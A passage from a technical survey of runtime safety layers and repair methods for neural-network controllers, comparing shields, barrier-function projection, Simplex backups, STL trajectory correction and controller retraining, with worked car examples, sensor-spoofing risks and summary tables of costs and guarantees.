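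The layer also needs a fallback when it can't meet its threshold. The slack in Ju and colleagues' formula provides one by ensuring that their optimisation problem has a solution even when no action fully meets the requirement. Wang and colleagues suggest planning a series of repaired actions instead of repairing one at a time, which could help a machine that needs sustained braking.

A better rule can bring the alarm forward. If the rule says only that the car must not touch the lorry, every crash may get nearly the same score, and the predictor's gradient gives little reason to brake. The designer could instead require

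$$\square\left(d - \frac{v^2}{2b} \ge 0\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the lorry. The margin is +5 m at a distance of 30 m and −5 m at 20 m, so it turns negative when stopping becomes impossible, not when the car hits the lorry. Braking also raises it at once, compared with coasting. The designer has to know $b$, and would choose the wet-road value to be cautious.

### When the sensors are wrong

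The controller and the predictor read the same measurements, so a false reading can cause errors in both. Suppose a ball is 0.24 m from the centre of a tray, but an attacker makes the sensor report 0.05 m. The controller leaves the tray level, and the predictor classifies this action as safe, so the repair layer adds no protection.

Attackers can also target the layer itself. An attacker could move the arm by supplying a false reading that makes a harmless action look unsafe and triggers a repair, even if the controller would have ignored that reading. An attacker with a copy of the predictor could use its gradient to find the small changes in the reading that most affect the score.

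Research on image classifiers shows that such attacks don't always require access to the machine's software. Kurakin and colleagues printed their altered images and photographed them with a phone, and many still fooled the classifier. The camera destroyed more of the subtle changes made by the basic iterative method, so those images survived less well than the ones made with the cruder single-step method. Wang and colleagues did not test MORTAR against false readings, so we don't know how easily an attacker could mislead it.

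Conformal prediction offers little help against falsified measurements. The shift-robust methods assume that past measurements are true and that new runs differ from old ones by a limited amount, but an attacker can choose how large to make the difference. Zhao and colleagues consider a hostile drone that ignores its swarm's control strategy, which changes how the swarm moves but leaves the measurements of that movement correct.

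A check against the laws of motion can catch tampering that changes a reading suddenly. A jump from 0.24 m to 0.05 m in one control period would mean the ball had moved at more than 11 m/s. An attacker could instead shift the reading by 1 mm per control period, which looks like a ball rolling at 6 cm/s, and reach the same false value in a little over three seconds. Detecting that would require a second sensor that the attacker does not control, such as a camera above the tray.

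## What do verified safety layers and repairs of the controller itself offer instead?

MORTAR cannot guarantee that a repaired action is safe, because it constrains the predictor's score, not the machine itself. Proving safety requires a model of how the machine moves. Engineers can use such a model to build a layer that checks each action, or to repair the controller before it goes back into service.

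### Shields built from a model

A shield blocks or replaces any action that would break a given rule. If the system has a finite number of states, a computer can derive the shield from that rule and a model of the system, as Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) explain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall along a row of cells. At each step, it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. A computer first marks every state in which all three choices hit the wall, such as a speed of 4 with one free cell left. It then marks every state in which each choice leads to the wall or to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The marked states form the losing set, from which no controller can avoid a crash.

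In this example the losing set has a simple formula. A car at speed $v$ that brakes from now on covers $v(v-1)/2$ more cells, so it is lost if it has fewer free cells than that. With 10 free cells and a speed of 4, the shield would treat the three choices as follows:

| Choice | Free cells afterwards | New speed | Cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 5 | 5 | 10 | Blocks |
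| Hold | 6 | 4 | 6 | Allows |
| Brake | 7 | 3 | 3 | Allows |

Speeding up would not hit the wall until two steps later, but by then no amount of braking could prevent the crash.

The proof holds for any controller, because the shield depends only on the model and the rule. Checking an action takes little more than a table lookup. Most of the computation goes into building the table. With 100 cells for each measurement, a car with a position and a speed has 10,000 states. A seven-joint arm has an angle and a speed for every joint, so it has $10^{28}$ states, not counting the ball's. A real car can also be anywhere within a cell, so the model has to include every move the car could make from any point in it. If the model leaves out a possible move, the proof no longer applies to the car.

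A shield can avoid the table by planning during operation. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) tested such a shield in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*. At each step, the shield uses a model to check whether a fallback plan could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. If not, it switches to the fallback. One test used a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe for 30 seconds. The other used mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb another.

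The shield rescued 26.6% of the failing starting states for the underwater vehicle and 3.1% for the car. It also intervened wrongly in 4.9% of the vehicle's runs that would have succeeded and 41.8% of the car's. Lu and colleagues attribute these results to long horizons and complicated dynamics, which caused errors in both the safety check and the search for a plan. Such errors can make a planning shield unreliable even if the theory behind it is sound.

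### Projection onto a set of provably safe actions

A barrier function can describe the safe states with a formula instead of a table. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use a function $B$ that is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one. At each step it must also satisfy

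$$B(s_{t+1}) \le \lambda B(s_t),$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $B$ is zero or negative now, it must be zero or negative at the next step too, and so at every later step. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state. A function that meets these conditions for a particular controller is a barrier certificate, a proof that the controller is safe.

A repair layer can apply the same condition to each action. It looks for the action nearest to the controller's proposal $a_0$ that satisfies

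$$B(f(s_t, a)) \le \lambda B(s_t),$$

where $f$ is the model that gives the next state. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer from 2018 solves a similar problem, but it relies on a learned one-step model and a limit that someone has chosen by hand. The barrier condition also ensures that the next state is one from which the system can stay safe, provided that some permitted action always satisfies the condition.

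In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from a stopped lorry, with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s². A suitable barrier function $B$ is the stopping distance minus the distance to the lorry, which is $25 - 30 = -5$. If the layer acts every 0.1 seconds and the controller proposes to coast, $B$ would rise to −3. With $\lambda = 0$, the layer would allow this because −3 is still below zero, and it would not brake until braking was almost unavoidable. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the next value has to be −4 or lower, so the layer brakes at about 4 m/s², half the car's full braking force. Full braking would keep $B$ at −5, so the layer always has an acceptable action as long as it starts in time.

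The calculation during operation can be very fast, as it was on Wabersich and colleagues' motor drive, but finding the barrier function is harder. For the car, it can be derived from school physics, but there is no such formula for an arm balancing a ball. Lv and colleagues represent theirs with a neural network, which they then have to verify. Building the original certificates took between 10 and 21 minutes for each of four small benchmark systems.

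Projection also affects learning if the layer is active while the controller trains, but not if an operator adds it to a finished controller. In the car example, proposals to coast, to accelerate gently and to accelerate hard all become the same braking command. They earn the same reward, so the controller can't learn from it to prefer one over another. A penalty on corrected proposals, like Ju and colleagues', makes this possible. The layer can also help learning, as it did for Dalal and colleagues' spaceship, which learned its task only with the layer.

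### Switching to a verified backup

The Simplex architecture pairs a learned controller with a simple backup that engineers have verified. Before deployment, a computer works out every state the machine could reach under the backup from a chosen set of starting states. If the set of reachable states stops growing and contains no unsafe states, the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely from any state in it. Maderbacher and colleagues call this set the recoverable region.

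At each control step, the layer uses the model to compute every state the learned controller's action could lead to. If they all lie in the recoverable region, the action goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over for that step. The machine never leaves the region, so the proof holds for any black-box controller.

A small recoverable region makes the backup intervene more often than necessary. In one example, a quantity $x$ must stay between −3 and 8, but the first region that the computer can prove safe runs only from −1 to 2. When the learned controller proposes an action that would take $x$ to 4, the computer proves that the backup could recover from there and extends the region to 4. From 6, the backup would let $x$ pass 8, so the computer finds a short sequence of actions that leads back into the region ("down" twice) and adds it to the backup as a patch. A second patch extends the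 region to 8.

Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. Computing the first recoverable region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, and checking each action took about 10 ms. MORTAR's controllers needed 7.5 ms on average, so adding this check would exceed the 16.67 ms available at 60 Hz, although the two studies used different computers. A proof that extended the region took less than a second, which can still be dozens of control periods. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest running these proofs in the background while the backup stays in control.

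In the model, the car's speed can change instantly, and the backup steers towards the centre of the track and stops. The proof therefore does not account for braking distance. To protect a real racing car, engineers would need a model that included braking, which would probably shrink the recoverable region.

The method can prove that a system obeys some rules with deadlines, as well as limits that apply all the time. In another test, it controlled two connected water tanks. If the level in one tank fell below 0.12 m, it had to reach 0.30 m within 30 time units. When the learned controller kept trying to fill the tanks, the system switched rapidly between the two controllers.

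A backup is difficult to provide for the robot-arm tasks in MORTAR's tests because their rules require the arm to complete the task by a deadline. A backup for the cube-stacking rule would itself have to stack the cube, and engineers who could verify such a controller would have less need for a learned one. The Simplex architecture is better suited to rules such as "never hit a person", because stopping the arm may be enough to satisfy them.

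### Correcting a planned trajectory

*Fast Constraint Extraction for Corrective Control under STL Specifications* (Besset, Tillet and colleagues, 2026) corrects a series of future commands instead of one action. The method starts with a planned trajectory that satisfies an STL rule under average conditions. Reachability analysis then computes a "tube" that contains every path the machine could take if its motors, steering or surroundings differed from the plan within known limits.

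If the whole tube satisfies the rule, no correction is necessary. If part of the tube crosses the edge of an obstacle or a target area, the outcome may be uncertain, but not every crossing matters. Suppose a car has to visit an area at some time between 5 and 7 seconds. If the tube lies entirely inside the area at 6 seconds, it doesn't matter that it was only partly inside at 5.5 seconds. The method traces each uncertainty through the formula and finds which sets of crossings, if fixed, would be enough to satisfy the rule. It then searches for the smallest change to the commands that fixes one of these sets without violating another part of the rule.

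In the main test, a simulated vehicle had to pass through two areas at set times, avoid two obstacles and finish in a goal area. With the uncorrected commands, the tube touched an obstacle. The corrected commands slowed the vehicle before the second area and sped it up afterwards, and the new tube satisfied the whole rule. The guarantee covers every disturbance within the assumed limits. For disturbances without a hard limit, such as random noise that follows a bell curve, the method can guarantee a minimum probability of success, such as 95%.

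The "fast" in the paper's title applies to only part of the computation. Tracing the uncertainties and computing the correction took roughly 50 ms on a laptop, but the reachability analysis took 5 to 10 seconds, or 300 to 600 control periods at 60 Hz. The search for a correction can also fail, and the machine then has to plan a new trajectory or stop safely. For now, the method is better suited to adjusting a plan several seconds ahead than to checking every command.

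### Retraining on repaired runs

A repaired controller doesn't need a layer to correct the same mistake at every step. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) looks for corrections in recorded runs, then retrains the controller on those corrections.

The method first runs the system many times and finds the runs that break an STL rule. For each one, it identifies when the violation occurs and searches for replacement commands that would have prevented it. These have to begin no later than the violation and should differ as little as possible from the original commands. In one example, a car follows another too closely because it brakes too late, and the repair makes it brake earlier. The method then reruns the system with the new commands, repairs any remaining violations, and adds the result to the training data.

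Lyu and colleagues tested the method on six neural controllers for cruise control, fuel control and a water tank. They trained these controllers by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. The search often finds several repairs, so they compared choosing the one that only just satisfies the rule, the one closest to the original commands, and a random one. The table shows the share of safe runs on 1,000 test cases.

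| Controller | Original | Just satisfies the rule | Closest to original | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

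Retraining improved safety in 12 of the 18 combinations and reduced it in the other six. In the worst case, failures rose from 2.6% to 24% of runs. No single choice was best for every controller, but the choice that did best on the training cases also did best on the test cases each time. A designer who tried all three and kept the best would therefore have improved every controller.

Repairing one failed run took between 3 and 11 minutes on average. For the second cruise controller, which had 1,800 failed runs, the repairs took about 12 days of computing. The retrained controller adds no computing time during operation, but it has no guarantee, because it may not reproduce the successful runs it was retrained on.

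Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2025), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, retrain a controller together with its certificate, without needing the equations of the system's motion. A monitor detects behaviour that violates the required property while the system runs and turns it into new training data. This raised the share of safe behaviour on two autonomous-system control tasks. Monitoring can reveal that a certificate is wrong, but without a model it can't prove that the certificate is right in states the system has not visited.

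### Keeping behaviour that already works

Retraining can break previously safe behaviour because the same weights determine the controller's action in every state. Lu and colleagues designed a repair method that protects starting states already proved safe. They divide the possible starting states into small regions, 2,000 for the underwater vehicle and 900 for mountain car, and run a verifier on each. A region that passes is safe under the model, but one that fails may also be safe, because the verifier sometimes cannot find a proof.

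The method then takes one failing region at a time and makes small random changes to the network's weights. It scores each change by

$$\text{average robustness in the failing region} + \lambda \times \text{average log robustness in the protected regions}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight given to protection. The logarithm falls steeply as a robustness score approaches zero, so the search avoids changes that bring a protected run close to failure. (Scores at or below zero have no logarithm, so the method uses a large negative value instead.) The search also rejects any change that makes a sampled run from a protected region fail. It sometimes accepts a slightly worse score, which helps it escape dead ends. The repair made no progress when ordinary gradient steps replaced this search.

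No region lost its proof of safety in either test. The method repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5% for mountain car. These figures include regions where all 100 sampled starting states succeeded but the verifier found no proof, so the evidence that the method preserves existing safe behaviour is stronger than the evidence that it repairs failures.

Reinforcement learning without this protection could repair about as many regions, but it invalidated earlier safety proofs. On mountain car, one version repaired 23.9% of the failing regions, while 89.1% of the regions previously proved safe lost their proof. Removing the protection from Lu and colleagues' method cut the repair time from 26 minutes to 27 seconds for the vehicle and from 6 minutes to 15 seconds for mountain car, but 9 regions lost their proofs for the vehicle and 29 for mountain car.

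Verification took far longer than repair. It averaged 6 minutes per region for the vehicle and 33 minutes for the car, or about 200 and 490 hours of computing for one pass over all the regions. The method requires one pass before the repair and another after it, although many processors can share the work. Both networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 or 16 neurons.

### Searching backwards from a failed proof

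*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a failed proof to find where the controller has to change. Its method, ReachECO, computes every state the system could reach at each step from the chosen starting states. When it finds a possible violation, it looks for a different action at that step. If none helps, it goes back one step and looks for an action that lets the system stay safe for two steps, then goes back another step and requires three, and so on.

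The example of the car and the wall shows why the search has to go backwards. Suppose the car has 10 free cells and a speed of 4, and the controller speeds up and then brakes twice:

| Step | Free cells | Speed | Controller's choice | Could another choice still prevent the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | Speed up | Yes, holding or braking |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | Brake | No |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Brake, and hit the wall | No |

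The last action before the crash is the best one available, so blocking it would achieve nothing. The mistake happened at step 1, two steps earlier, when a crash was not yet imminent. ReachECO would go back and change the action there. Lyu and colleagues similarly argue that banning a single action during operation does not prevent a violation in a system with continuous motion. This criticism applies mainly to layers that check only one step ahead. A shield built from the losing set would have stopped the car from speeding up, and MORTAR might have done so if its predictor had learned that such an action usually leads to a crash.

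ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and choose one action for each. This makes verification easier and lets the method change the action in one cell without changing the others. Two repairs can still conflict, because runs that pass through the same cell may need different actions there. The method then searches for a combination of actions that satisfies every repair. If it finds none, it goes further back toward the starting states, and if it reaches them without a solution, it reports that it could not repair the controller. Kresse and colleagues prove that when the method returns a repaired controller, no run of the modelled system from the starting states can break the rule within the period checked. In some cases the proof covers unlimited time.

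On an adaptive cruise control task, the method repaired all five controllers and certified them as safe for unlimited time. Given only a definition of collision and full braking as the sole replacement action, it took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6% of the controllers' actions. Given the exact losing set, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2%. Supervised retraining, with a verifier to find the failures, also produced certified controllers, but it needed the losing set, took 25 seconds and changed 96.9% of the actions.

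In another test, the original controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, yet the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. The sampled runs almost never visited several of these cells. Either the verifier found failures too rare for testing to catch, or its calculations were too cautious and some repairs were unnecessary.

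The repairs add little computation during operation. The controllers in these tests are logic circuits, and each repair is a small extra circuit that runs mostly in parallel with the original. A conventional neural network like those in MORTAR's tests does not divide its inputs into cells, so engineers would first have to convert it or train a new controller. Kresse and colleagues also say the most important remaining challenge is handling systems with more dimensions. A robot arm with a moving ball has many more than their examples.

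### Repairing a certificate after the surroundings change

A proof can become invalid after deployment, for example when someone puts a new obstacle in a robot's path. Lv and colleagues repair the proof's certificate only in a box around the obstacle.

The method first changes only the last layer of the certificate's neural network. That layer outputs a weighted sum, so the barrier conditions become linear constraints on the weights, which a computer can solve quickly. The method checks these constraints on a grid of states, with a margin large enough to cover the states in between. If no weights work, it also adjusts the controller inside the box, and if that fails, it retrains both the controller and the certificate there. Finally, it checks that the system stays safe when entering or leaving the box.

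On four simulated systems, the method took between 50 seconds and 15.5 minutes to handle the first new obstacle. Later obstacles usually took less time because the method could reuse the previous repair. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's. The size of the box also mattered. On two of the systems, a box 40% smaller than the default left no workable repair, while one 40% larger required local retraining.

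Lv and colleagues report that local repair was on average 17.3 times as fast as full retraining. This average covers only three cases, in which repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast, because full retraining did not finish within two hours in the others.

They also compared the total computing time with that of a shield over 200 runs. The table gives the results for two systems, each with three new obstacles.

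| System | Local repair, total time | Shield, total time | Shield interventions | Success with repair | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 95.7 s | 573.2 s | 1,354 | 100% | 97% |
| B2 | 115.4 s | 158.6 s | 389 | 100% | 99% |

Repair requires computation once, while the shield adds computation to every run. If the shield used the same amount in each run, local repair would require less computation overall after about 34 runs on B1 and 146 on B2. Repair therefore makes sense for an obstacle that stays, such as a new pillar in a warehouse, while a shield is more practical for a person who walks past. The shield can also act immediately, whereas a robot waiting for a repair has to stop or avoid the area.

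The comparison applies less to fast layers like MORTAR. The shield used about 0.4 seconds of computing time per intervention, including its routine checks, while MORTAR added an average of 1.3 ms per control step. If a layer finishes within the control period, its total computing time matters mainly for energy use and other programs on the same computer.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on whether the operator can change the controller and whether there is a trustworthy model of the machine. If the controller can't be changed and there is no model, a learned layer such as MORTAR is the only option in the table, but a good model allows a verified layer to offer a guarantee. Repairing the controller is possible if its owner can retrain or patch it, and suits machines with no computing time to spare. The times come from different tasks and computers, so they give only a rough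 idea of scale.

| Method | Access to the network | Model of the machine | Time before deployment | Time added per control step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORTAR (Wang and colleagues) | None | None, but needs a simulator or machine for recordings | 5,000 recorded runs, then training | 1.3 ms on average | None |
| Shield from a finite model | None | All possible moves between states | Grows exponentially with the number of measurements | A table lookup | Every run of the model, with any controller |
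| Projection with a barrier function | None | Equations of motion and a valid barrier function | 10–21 minutes for Lv and colleagues' original certificates | 0.028 ms at worst for one motor drive | Every run of the model that starts in the safe set |
| Simplex (Maderbacher and colleagues) | None | Model of the machine and a verified backup | About 20 minutes for the racing car | About 10 ms | Every run of the model that starts in the recoverable region |
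| STL correction (Besset and colleagues) | No weights, but needs the planned commands and feedback rule | Equations of motion with limits on disturbances | Time to plan a trajectory that satisfies the rule | About 50 ms plus 5–10 s per correction, not per step | Every disturbance within the limits, if a correction exists |
| AutoRepair (Lyu and colleagues) | Retraining | Simulator | 3–11 minutes per failed run, then retraining | None | None |
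| Monitoring and retraining (Yu and colleagues) | Retraining | None | Time to collect violations and retrain | None once monitoring ends | None for unvisited states |
| Repair with protection (Lu and colleagues) | Changes to the weights | Equations of motion | 6–26 minutes, plus 6–33 minutes of verification per region and pass | None | Only regions that pass verification |
| ReachECO (Kresse and colleagues) | Ability to patch a controller with a finite number of cells | Equations of motion with safe error bounds | 19 s and 42 s in two tests | Very little | Every run of the model from the chosen starting states |
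| Local certificate repair (Lv and colleagues) | Controller and certificate, with retraining if needed | Equations of motion | 50 s to 15.5 minutes for the first new obstacle | None | Every run of the model, around old and new obstacles |
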